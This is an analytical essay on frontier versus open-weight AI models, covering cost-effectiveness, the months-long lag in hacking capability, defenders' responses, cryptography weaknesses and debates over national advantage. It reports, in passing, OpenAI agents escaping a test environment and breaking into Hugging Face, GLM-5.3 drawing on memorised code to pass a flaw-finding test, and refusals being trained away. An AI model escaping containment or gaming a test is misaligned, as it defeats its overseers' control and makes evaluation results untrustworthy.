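The cheapest model is easily the best value on the routine jobs but not on the analysis, where people's time costs far more than the AI. Checking costs the same whichever model did the work, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The more expensive model is worth using when its gain in success rate, multiplied by the cost of a failure (F), exceeds the difference in price. Fable 5 costs $2.71 more per job than DeepSeek V4 Pro. A gain of about 4.5 percentage points justifies that if a failure costs $60, but no gain is large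 enough if a failure costs $2.

This budget assumes that the checker catches every mistake. If one failure in ten slips through and costs the office $1,000, the average failure costs $154, and a gain of less than two points is enough to justify Fable 5. So the case for cheap models is strongest where mistakes are easy to spot and cheap to fix.

Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that using frontier AI for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". A test by Bloomberg and the benchmarking company Vals AI, quoted on DSHR's Blog, supports him. Seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop from the same instructions, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The two best came from Fable 5, at $48.99, and Kimi K3, at $11.99. Both prices are small next to a web designer's fee, but the difference would matter to a company that needed thousands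 of such sites.

The price gap is narrower on long jobs. On AA-Briefcase, a private Artificial Analysis test of office projects with thousands of input files, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took nearly an hour and cost $10.57 per task. Fable 5 cost $22.30, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Fable 5 met 56% of the graders' requirements and K3 met 51%. If Fable 5's success rate on whole jobs were also 5 percentage points higher, it would be worth the extra money only where a failure costs the office more than about $235, or four hours of its time. It is quite plausible that a failure on this kind of project would cost more than that.

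Some closed models are cheap too. In July, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 on the index at $0.21 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 got the same score at $0.32, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Kimi K3 costs almost as much as OpenAI's flagship of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $1.04. Moonshot charges nearly four times as much per output token for K3 as it did for K2.6. Still, the cheapest near-frontier model of the summer, an update to DeepSeek V4 Flash, had open weights. Willison noted that it scored 50 at under three cents per task.

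Prices fall at the frontier too. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task, in a comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026). Costs from before and after the index's autumn revision are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's cost on the new tasks as $10.85.

### Work that even the frontier hasn't mastered

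For some jobs, even the best models are not yet good enough. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change written by AI, which is a stricter standard than whether the code runs. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build the benchmark and that each task took 40 hours of work.

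Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that graders in that version marked each submission against a weighted list of requirements, gave it zero if it failed any essential one, and averaged the scores over five attempts. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on it, 49.1%, in Anthropic's November comparison. If version 2.0 keeps the old scoring, 49.1% is an average grade, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

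This is threshold work, because a maintainer either merges a change or doesn't. But no model reaches the threshold reliably, so each improvement still saves somebody time, and customers have a reason to buy the best model available. That reason would weaken once cheap models could consistently write mergeable code. Cognition sells a coding agent and benefits from interest in hard coding tests, but the low scores do little to promote its product.

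People who use these models for a living also report a difference that some benchmarks miss. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their own agent tests, yet they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. One reason they gave is that benchmarks are imperfect measures of real work. The other, which has little to do with the model's ability, is that Anthropic has built better products around it, such as the programming tool Claude Code.

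### What revenue and token counts can show

According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic was earning money at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. DSHR's Blog quotes an estimate of about $40 billion for OpenAI. Customers paid these sums while much cheaper models were on sale, so many of them must have thought the more expensive models were worth the difference. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that models behind the frontier are already good enough for most valuable work.

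The leading AI companies' revenue is weaker evidence of demand for frontier models than it looks. It includes sales of their cheaper models, and of tools like Claude Code that customers might want even with a weaker model inside. Open-weight models good enough for serious agent work, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, appeared only in June and July, so most of Anthropic's growth came before buyers had a close substitute. Some firms also avoid Chinese models for security reasons. Current revenue also doesn't show that the companies can pay for the chips they have ordered. DSHR's Blog, which is sceptical of them, puts their contracted payments for computing at $852 billion over 2027 and 2028, against present revenue of perhaps $100 billion a year.

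Revenue also understates what cheap models are worth. If a four-cent task saves a clerk an hour worth $60, the seller records four cents. If the clerk's company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company records any revenue.

Token counts have the opposite fault, because a token that corrects a spelling mistake counts the same as one that finds a security flaw. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, according to Hindustan Times, while Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1. If a company sent 90% of its output tokens to V4 Flash and 10% to Fable 5.1, 95% of its spending would go to Anthropic. The investor who told Axios that open models would handle 95% of companies' queries could therefore be right even if frontier companies kept nearly all the revenue.

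The most popular source of token counts, the marketplace OpenRouter, also covers only a fraction of AI use. Its customers are mainly software developers who can switch models easily, which makes them more sensitive to price than a hospital with a yearly contract. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March. But the Fireworks figure is from August, and the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT.

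Buyers' choices would be more informative if the frontier model suddenly became unavailable. Something close to this happened in June, when Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide for three weeks after the US government tried to restrict it to American citizens. Hindustan Times reports that many companies tried open-weight models as a result. OpenRouter customers' use of leading Chinese models tripled that month, but their use of American ones also rose by two-thirds, and GLM-5.2 came out in the same weeks. Some companies that switched may have found the cheaper models good enough, while others may only have wanted a supplier that no government could suddenly cut off.

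## How long do dangerous capabilities stay with the leading developers?

Claude Fable 5 briefly went off the market in June after the US government tried to restrict it. No government could withdraw Kimi K3, an open-weight model, because anyone may already have a copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see how people use the model, ban those who misuse it or take it back, and users can train away its refusals. This matters little if the model can only draft emails, but if it can break into computer networks, the lag between closed and open models is also the time everyone else has to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as time to prepare in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities.

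### Why the leaders meet new dangers first

Pilz and colleagues describe how a capability spreads with a simple function:

p = f_t(i)

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training compute, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f_t is the rate at which money turns into performance at date t. This rate improves as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders' models improve too.

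The biggest spenders therefore reach a new capability first, whether it is useful or dangerous, and others reach it as the cost falls. Suppose the effective compute a dollar buys quadruples each year, as in the MIT group's example. A developer with a constant budget of a tenth of what the leader spent reaches the capability about 20 months after the leader, and one with a thousandth reaches it about five years after.

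Those waits apply only to people who have to train the model themselves. Once any developer publishes the weights of a model with the capability, the wait ends for everyone who can rent a suitable server. Pilz and colleagues also allow for exceptions to the order. A small specialised model, such as one that predicts how proteins behave, might be dangerous but cheap to train, and a leader might release a model before noticing what it can do.

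Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from the same falling costs in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She separates policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Chip export controls can work for the frontier because training there takes enormous clusters. They can't contain a fixed capability for long, because it needs less and less computing power, and authorities would eventually have to monitor every gaming computer. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year.

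Toner proposes using the delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer, instead. It begins when experts can see what attackers will soon be able to do and ends when the capability is widely available. During it, governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and software makers could build the best models into defensive tools. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of model weights, and testers can lengthen it by spotting dangers earlier. Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. It could fail if several dangers arrive at once, or if somebody finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

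### The lag on hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

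The same month, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights became public. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

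A one-in-ten success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try again. If the true rate is 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts against a real company might set off alarms, though, whereas the test network had no defenders and no penalty for being noticed. It also contained a route that the testers had planted. The result supports only the conclusion that K3 can attack small, badly defended networks on its own once it has a foothold.

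K3 did not stay the best open-weight model for long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, at first offering it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its weights were public by September. In October, Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index.

Anthropic found a shorter lag in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests, so at the old pace open models should have needed about a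 year to match it. On this test they took roughly five months.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the finding. But CAISI, which has no model to sell, also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A better reason for caution comes from tests by the security company Irregular, described in Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular planted flaws in public code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. So here too, public test material may make the lag look too short, although Irregular has seen closed models draw on memory in the same way.

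### What defenders did with five months

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before open-weight models caught up.

Some of the rise in disclosed flaws would have happened without early access. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a paper on 13 large American firms that had early access. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms. The gain is about 40% when the comparison group is 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which probably already had unusually good security teams. Even so, a gain of 40% in a few months is large.

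Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody repairs the software and its users install the repair. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that most attacks exploit known flaws that organisations haven't yet fixed, because IT staff have to test each update and often have to shut systems down to install it. Suppose a freely available model can use any of 20 flaws in a hospital's software, and the hospital has installed each repair with 95% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it has closed all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36%. If the probability for each repair is 99%, that chance rises to 82%, and if it is 90%, the chance falls to 12%. In this example, the hospital gains more from installing updates faster than from a better model for finding flaws.

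Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the gap between publishing and shipping fixes by shipping sooner, but organisations that take months to update remain exposed no matter how long frontier models stay private.

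On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a much better protected simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market since September at the latest. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one will be able to do the same by about April 2027. More than two months of that time had passed before defenders learned of the danger.

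### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both say the public faces no immediate threat.

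This case fits Pilz and colleagues' account closely. Developers with enormous budgets found the danger first and warned the government before anyone else was known to have the capability. Defenders also have a replacement ready. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer generation of cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, which uses different mathematics. (Anthropic had separately published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of those standards on 30 November, but experts consider it far from practical.)

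Replacing vulnerable cryptography takes years. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. New equipment for US national security systems must meet the new standards from January 2027, and federal agencies have until 2030 to finish the transition, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. An executive order this year moved that deadline up from 2035. Some hardware has built-in cryptography, and MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that owners may have to replace the hardware entirely.

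If open-weight models could find the same weaknesses six or seven months after the leaders, attackers might know of them by mid-2027, about three years before the federal deadline. But that lag comes from tests of hacking, and nobody has measured one for discoveries in mathematics. The lag for mathematics could be longer, since the companies used models they haven't released. It could also be shorter, because other developers now know there is something to find, and a thief would need only the method, not the model. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the risk of theft from the companies, and reports a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. New cryptography can't protect data they have already copied, so if the weaknesses turn out to allow practical decryption, which neither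 company has said, a lag wouldn't give defenders time to protect that data.

The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend the research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in a statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The access effect supports their argument over a period of years, but over the next few months the argument depends on secrecy. By Toner's reasoning, finding a weakness early lengthens the buffer if the method stays private, but ends it if the method leaks.

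### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can download open-weight models too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used open models in its defence because it couldn't get access to capable enough frontier models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Cheap models also let smaller companies test their own systems. In simulated break-ins run by Vals AI, an open DeepSeek model met 73% of its objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt, and a restricted OpenAI model met 81% at $17 to $46, Mediafax reports.

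Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people call "Black October". Lambert now doubts that "fine" was the right word, but he still expects the industry to muddle through and largely stands by his argument that open models balance attack and defence.

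The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released publicly in April. By September, defenders had spent five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. A public release in April would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

Critics also doubt that defenders can adapt as fast as attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

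How much a stronger model helps defenders depends on the kind of harm. In network security, each side responds to the other, so a defender with a frontier model may keep an advantage over an attacker with an open one. Pilz and colleagues add that rich companies can run many more copies. In the harder of the two Vals AI break-ins, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Defenders with the better model could therefore close some routes that the open model would miss.

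Breaking a cipher is a threshold, like reaching the maximum score on a test. Once an attacker has a practical method, only replacing the cipher helps the defender, even if the defender has a more capable model.

Biology may be closer to the cipher than to the network, because even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent made with a weaker one, as Pilz and colleagues point out. Models already outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Toner suggests some defences that don't depend on having the best AI model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad vaccines. Vaccines usually take years to develop, far longer than any lag that testers measured in 2026.

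## Does wide use of AI decide which country gains most?

The argument for spreading cheap models depends on the premise that national advantage goes to the country that uses AI most widely. The fullest historical case for this is Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding concluded that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, though people now often use the argument to claim that China is winning.

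### Ding's theory

Ding argues that the big gains from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, come from ordinary businesses, decades after the technology appears. These technologies keep improving and make other inventions more useful. A factory that buys an electric motor gains little until somebody redesigns the work around it, and that takes an engineer who understands both the motor and the factory. So the country that trains many competent engineers should do better than the one with the most brilliant scientists. An older theory holds instead that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

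Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, summarises and disputes his argument. In his account of the first revolution, Britain pulled ahead because mechanical skills spread through many trades, helped by institutes that taught mechanics at night and associations that connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the second, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and American productivity surged. In the third, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses of all kinds adopted computers and benefited in the 1990s.

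The Japanese case is the most important because the two theories predict different outcomes for it. If dominance in a new industry decided which country gained most, Japan should have overtaken the United States.

### How far three cases can carry it

Three cases is a small sample. Picking at random between two rival countries would get all three right one time in eight, and Ding knew the outcomes when building the theory.

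Japan's failure to overtake the United States has other possible explanations. The political scientist David Kang objects that Japan had far fewer people and never carried out the economic reforms it needed. Its economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019, which Kang thinks a failure to spread computers can't explain. Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger, with about 85% of American output per person in the early 1990s and a total output 71% of America's. Those two figures must use different exchange rates, since Japan had half as many people and at 85% of American output per person would have produced about 43% as much. Even at full American productivity, its economy would have been half the size of America's. Japan could have overtaken the United States in productivity, which is what Ding set out to explain, but hardly in total output.

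The book's statistical chapter, which covers many more countries, examines whether training in software engineering goes with wider use of computers, so it supports the claim that skills help technology spread. The claim that this spread changes which country is strongest still rests mostly on the three cases. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two more of the reviewers, ask whether the causation could run the other way, with ambitious states spreading technology because they already want power. They add that many countries that adopt technology well never become great powers.

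Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, objects on more practical grounds that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that if its effects take decades, no politician will plan for them. The history is good evidence that inventing something first isn't enough. It is much weaker evidence that wide use is enough, or that AI, which can help install itself, will face the same delays. Wei and Solingen themselves raise the possibility that it won't.

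Ding's theory is also about use within a country. If an American company uses a Chinese model to answer customers' questions, American productivity rises, which is an American gain under the theory. Much of the evidence people cite for a Chinese lead in diffusion is about foreigners using Chinese models.

### Applying it to AI

An essay in the magazine Noema, which ChinaTalk summarised in 2023, applied the argument to AI. It urged American policymakers to shift their attention from research to adoption, so that AI would spread faster than electricity did. It said the government should work out which existing laws apply to AI and which of them conflict, so that companies know which rules to follow. The government should also adapt education and prepare for resistance from established industries and voters. None of these steps required giving up the frontier or using second-rate models.

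The essay's prediction that America's technical lead would erode anyway has proved half right. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, consistent with the essay's account of open research and mobile talent. But ChinaTalk also estimated that China was a year or two from making chips roughly as good as Nvidia's. Three years later, Huawei is expected to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites.

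China's AI Plus programme aims to put AI into industry, public services, consumer products and government. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. How much these targets mean depends on what officials count. If a phone with a built-in assistant is enough, China could reach 70% without any change in how its factories work.

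The historian Victor Seow, reviewing Ding's book, warns that national figures on technology adoption depend on whose measure the state uses, and that systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy. This warning is quite relevant to a target that local officials have to report progress on.

Measured use in China is lower, though no single figure measures exactly what the target does. ByteDance's rival to ChatGPT has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If nearly all of them live in China, that is a little over a quarter of the population, and users of other Chinese chatbots would add to it. ChatGPT has more than twice that many users worldwide each week. Ding points out in ChinAI that Chinese companies have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong suppliers such as Alibaba. Cloud adoption is only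 a proxy for AI use, but a company that has never moved its records onto a modern computer system will struggle to let an AI agent work with them.

The answer may be different for factories. An essay from the Harvard Kennedy School argues that spreading AI through the physical economy takes a system in which the central government sets a direction that local governments follow, state investors fund companies that build applications, and manufacturers are willing to try humanoid robots and AI agents on the factory floor. It argues that China has such a system and that leading in language models doesn't create one. Ding's theory puts more weight on training engineers, which Ding suggests decentralised systems may do better. The two accounts therefore predict that the United States leads in offices and that China possibly leads in factories. Cloud adoption rates can't show whether the prediction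 about factories is right.

### Downloads, copies and tokens

The most quoted evidence of Chinese success abroad comes from Hugging Face. Up to Speed's *China's open-source bet* reports a study by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American ones for 15.86% by August 2025. The lead was just over one percentage point, the two countries together made up only a third of the total, and the figure is more than a year old. Downloads also don't measure use, because one copy might serve a million customers or sit unused, and an automated system can download the same file every night.

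Another measure is the number of derivatives, which are modified versions that people upload to the same site. Alibaba's Qwen family had over 100,000 of them in March, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a report for a commission that advises the US Congress. It now has more than 150,000, against 83,000 for Google's models, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study. These numbers show that developers like working with Qwen, but they are a poor measure of how much the derivatives are used, because one person can upload the same model in a dozen compressed formats.

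Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption drives improvement, which drives more adoption. The link from adoption to improvement is weak for open models. A company that runs its own chatbot sees every conversation, but Alibaba learns how people use downloaded copies of its models only when they publish their changes or report problems.

Munga's study of African developers describes Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages that runs on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work, its developer switched to Google's open-weight Gemma, which costs about the same to train, needs less computing power to run and fits on a phone. Gemma also handles speech as well as text, which is useful where many people can't read. Munga concludes that these developers choose by cost, access and fit, and that American companies could win them over with competitive open models. Sunflower is only one project in one country,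 but its developer was hardly locked in to China, since it switched to an American model that was smaller and suited phones better.

The best-known figure for use inside the United States comes from OpenRouter. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens American customers requested there in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter can't count models that companies run on their own servers, so it misses much of the use of open models, which makes the 60% too low. It also misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which makes it too high. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the figure can't represent the American economy as a whole.

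On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. It calls such models widespread but hard to track. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the report's three company examples. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

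The report is good evidence about those three companies, which gave the investigators documents and briefings. It can't show how common such use is, because the committees went to companies they already suspected of using Chinese models. Uren, citing the report, notes that American models cost up to 30 times more per token, but the report has no estimate of what companies pay to run open models themselves.

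### Who gains when others run a free model

The House chairmen think Beijing is deliberately making other countries depend on its technology, and they want Chinese models out of federal systems and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. To see what China would gain from such dependence, take an American company with three ways of getting its AI:

| How the company gets its AI | Who earns from the model | Who can cut it off | Whose chips run it |
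|---|---|---|---|
| Buys access to Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the US government through it | American designs |
| Runs a downloaded Kimi K3 on a rented American server | The server's owner | The server's owner | American designs |
| Buys access to K3 from Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot, or the Chinese government through it | Largely Nvidia's, rented overseas |

Only the last arrangement gives China both income and the ability to cut off access. In the middle one, which worries Congress most, the money goes to American companies. The China specialist Samm Sacks makes a similar point about privacy in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. Whether American customers' data goes to China depends on who owns and operates the server, not on where the model was made.

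Company revenues fit this. China's six leading AI companies together bring in about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Based on revenue estimates from last summer, that would be roughly $10 billion a year compared with more than $100 billion.

China could also benefit indirectly from giving its models away. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists five reasons for doing so, including prestige and the chance to undermine the revenue of America's leading labs. If free models hold down the price of all but the best AI, American developers will have less money for their next training runs. This strategy could work eventually, but Anthropic's sales were growing faster than ever last summer, when cheap Chinese models were already on the market.

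The strategy may also be partly a matter of necessity. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, presents it as a deliberate choice by a government that doubts the best model will decide the contest. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to industry constraints as well as policy. A company that can't buy enough chips to serve users worldwide loses less by letting them run its models on their own hardware.

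The case for Chinese leverage is strongest on access. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* shows that government-backed AI projects in other countries are built on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped to fund, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. It was Japan's largest model when it launched in March. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The article warns that an institution that spreads a resource can also ration it.

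Beijing can't recall the weights that Japan and Singapore already have. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing new ones, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests some limits may be coming, although Xi Jinping has publicly urged the industry to embrace open source. On Raschka's December figures, a country that lost access to new Chinese models and switched to the best American open model would fall back by about three months, and would have to pay to adapt a new base model. That is a small setback compared with losing Claude Fable 5 altogether, as customers did in June.

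The penalty would grow if American companies stopped making open models, which is one reason the chairmen and Uren both want the government to support American open models. The chairmen also say that ordinary security tests may miss hidden flaws in a Chinese model, but Uren finds this part of their report vague and thinks it would apply to any AI system. DoorDash says it treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

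Chips are the largest American advantage in AI. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a Chinese model that becomes popular outside China creates demand for Nvidia's hardware. If Chinese developers tuned their models to run best on Huawei's chips, exporting models could eventually lead to chip exports too, but Huawei doesn't make nearly enough chips for that now.

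### Ambition and achievement

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, argued in December that Americans persistently overrate China's position. Qian describes six "but China" beliefs that people use to argue against regulating AI at home. Three are about inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about outcomes (commercial success, use of open-weight models, and diffusion). Qian thinks people who hold these beliefs mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture.

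Electricity is the clearest example of a resource that people mistake for a capability. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its industry uses nearly two-thirds of that, and spare power doesn't help a developer that lacks advanced chips. As for talent, some prominent researchers have gone home to run Chinese labs, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

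According to Qian, confusion between ambition and achievement usually comes from central government documents. The AI Plus targets come from such a document, and the best measurements of Chinese business use suggest less adoption than the targets imply. The evidence from abroad is better, since Qwen is popular with developers. But Airbnb, Sea-Lion and Sunflower were picked as examples because they are striking, and Qian warns about relying on such examples.

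Qian's argument is meant to show only that China's strengths couldn't produce a surge at the frontier during a slowdown of a year or so. It doesn't settle whether China could gain more than the United States from twenty years of patient adoption. Qian shows that Chinese companies are behind now, but late adopters have caught up before. Ding, who thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", says only that the United States is better positioned "at present".

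### A lead that compounds

A more basic objection to Ding's theory is that AI may break the historical pattern. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, made an early version of this objection. It argued that superintelligent AI would compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade, that automated labour could push economic growth into the tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' within a decade at most.

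An economy that grows 30% a year for a decade ends up about ten times as large as one that starts level and grows 3% a year, assuming the follower never gets the same technology. If the follower's growth also jumps to 30%, but later, each year of delay multiplies the ratio between the two economies by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. The ratio stays constant once both grow at 30%. A one-year lag therefore makes the leader's economy 26% larger than the follower's, and a three-year lag makes it twice as large. Testers measured lags of under a year in 2026, so a dramatic gap would require something else that lengthens the lag or shuts the follower out.

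Anthropic describes a loop in which more chips lead to better algorithms and then to AI that improves its successors, which would lengthen the lag each year. Anthropic ranks capability first, but it concedes that intelligence alone won't be sufficient. It says China could make up for weaker models if it built near-frontier AI into its economy and security services faster and won customers worldwide with subsidised low-cost models. That is close to the premise that diffusion decides the contest.

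Ding allows in ChinAI that self-improving AI might spread faster than earlier technologies, but cites OpenAI's experience as a reason for doubt. Three engineers there built a software product without any hand-written code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and had to reorganise their jobs around giving the agents goals and checking the results. Ding argues that if a tiny team of specialists needed that much adjustment, an entire economy or army will need far longer.

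The case of OpenAI's three engineers is weak evidence about a whole economy, and agents have improved considerably since. Better agents could clean up their own work, and companies might take on an AI that can do an accountant's whole job more as they would hire an employee than as they would adopt a new machine. But hospitals, courts and armies would still have to decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes, and a more capable model would not obviously speed up those decisions.

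The two sides therefore disagree mainly about time. If AI takes ten years or more to change national power, a lead of a few months is worth little. Ding thinks export controls may then do more harm than good, because they push China to build its own chips. If AI transforms research and weapons by 2028, whoever is ahead then may set the terms before the slower contest over adoption has properly begun. None of the three industrial revolutions had a technology that sped up its own development as much as AI would in this second case, so they can't show which view is right.

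### The lead as room to slow down

A frontier lead can also leave room for caution. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind over the summer because AI was advancing much faster as it began to help build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, having democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and then seeking agreement with China.

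The size of the American lead limits the second step. Amodei argues that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He would therefore keep chip controls and act against distillation and model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

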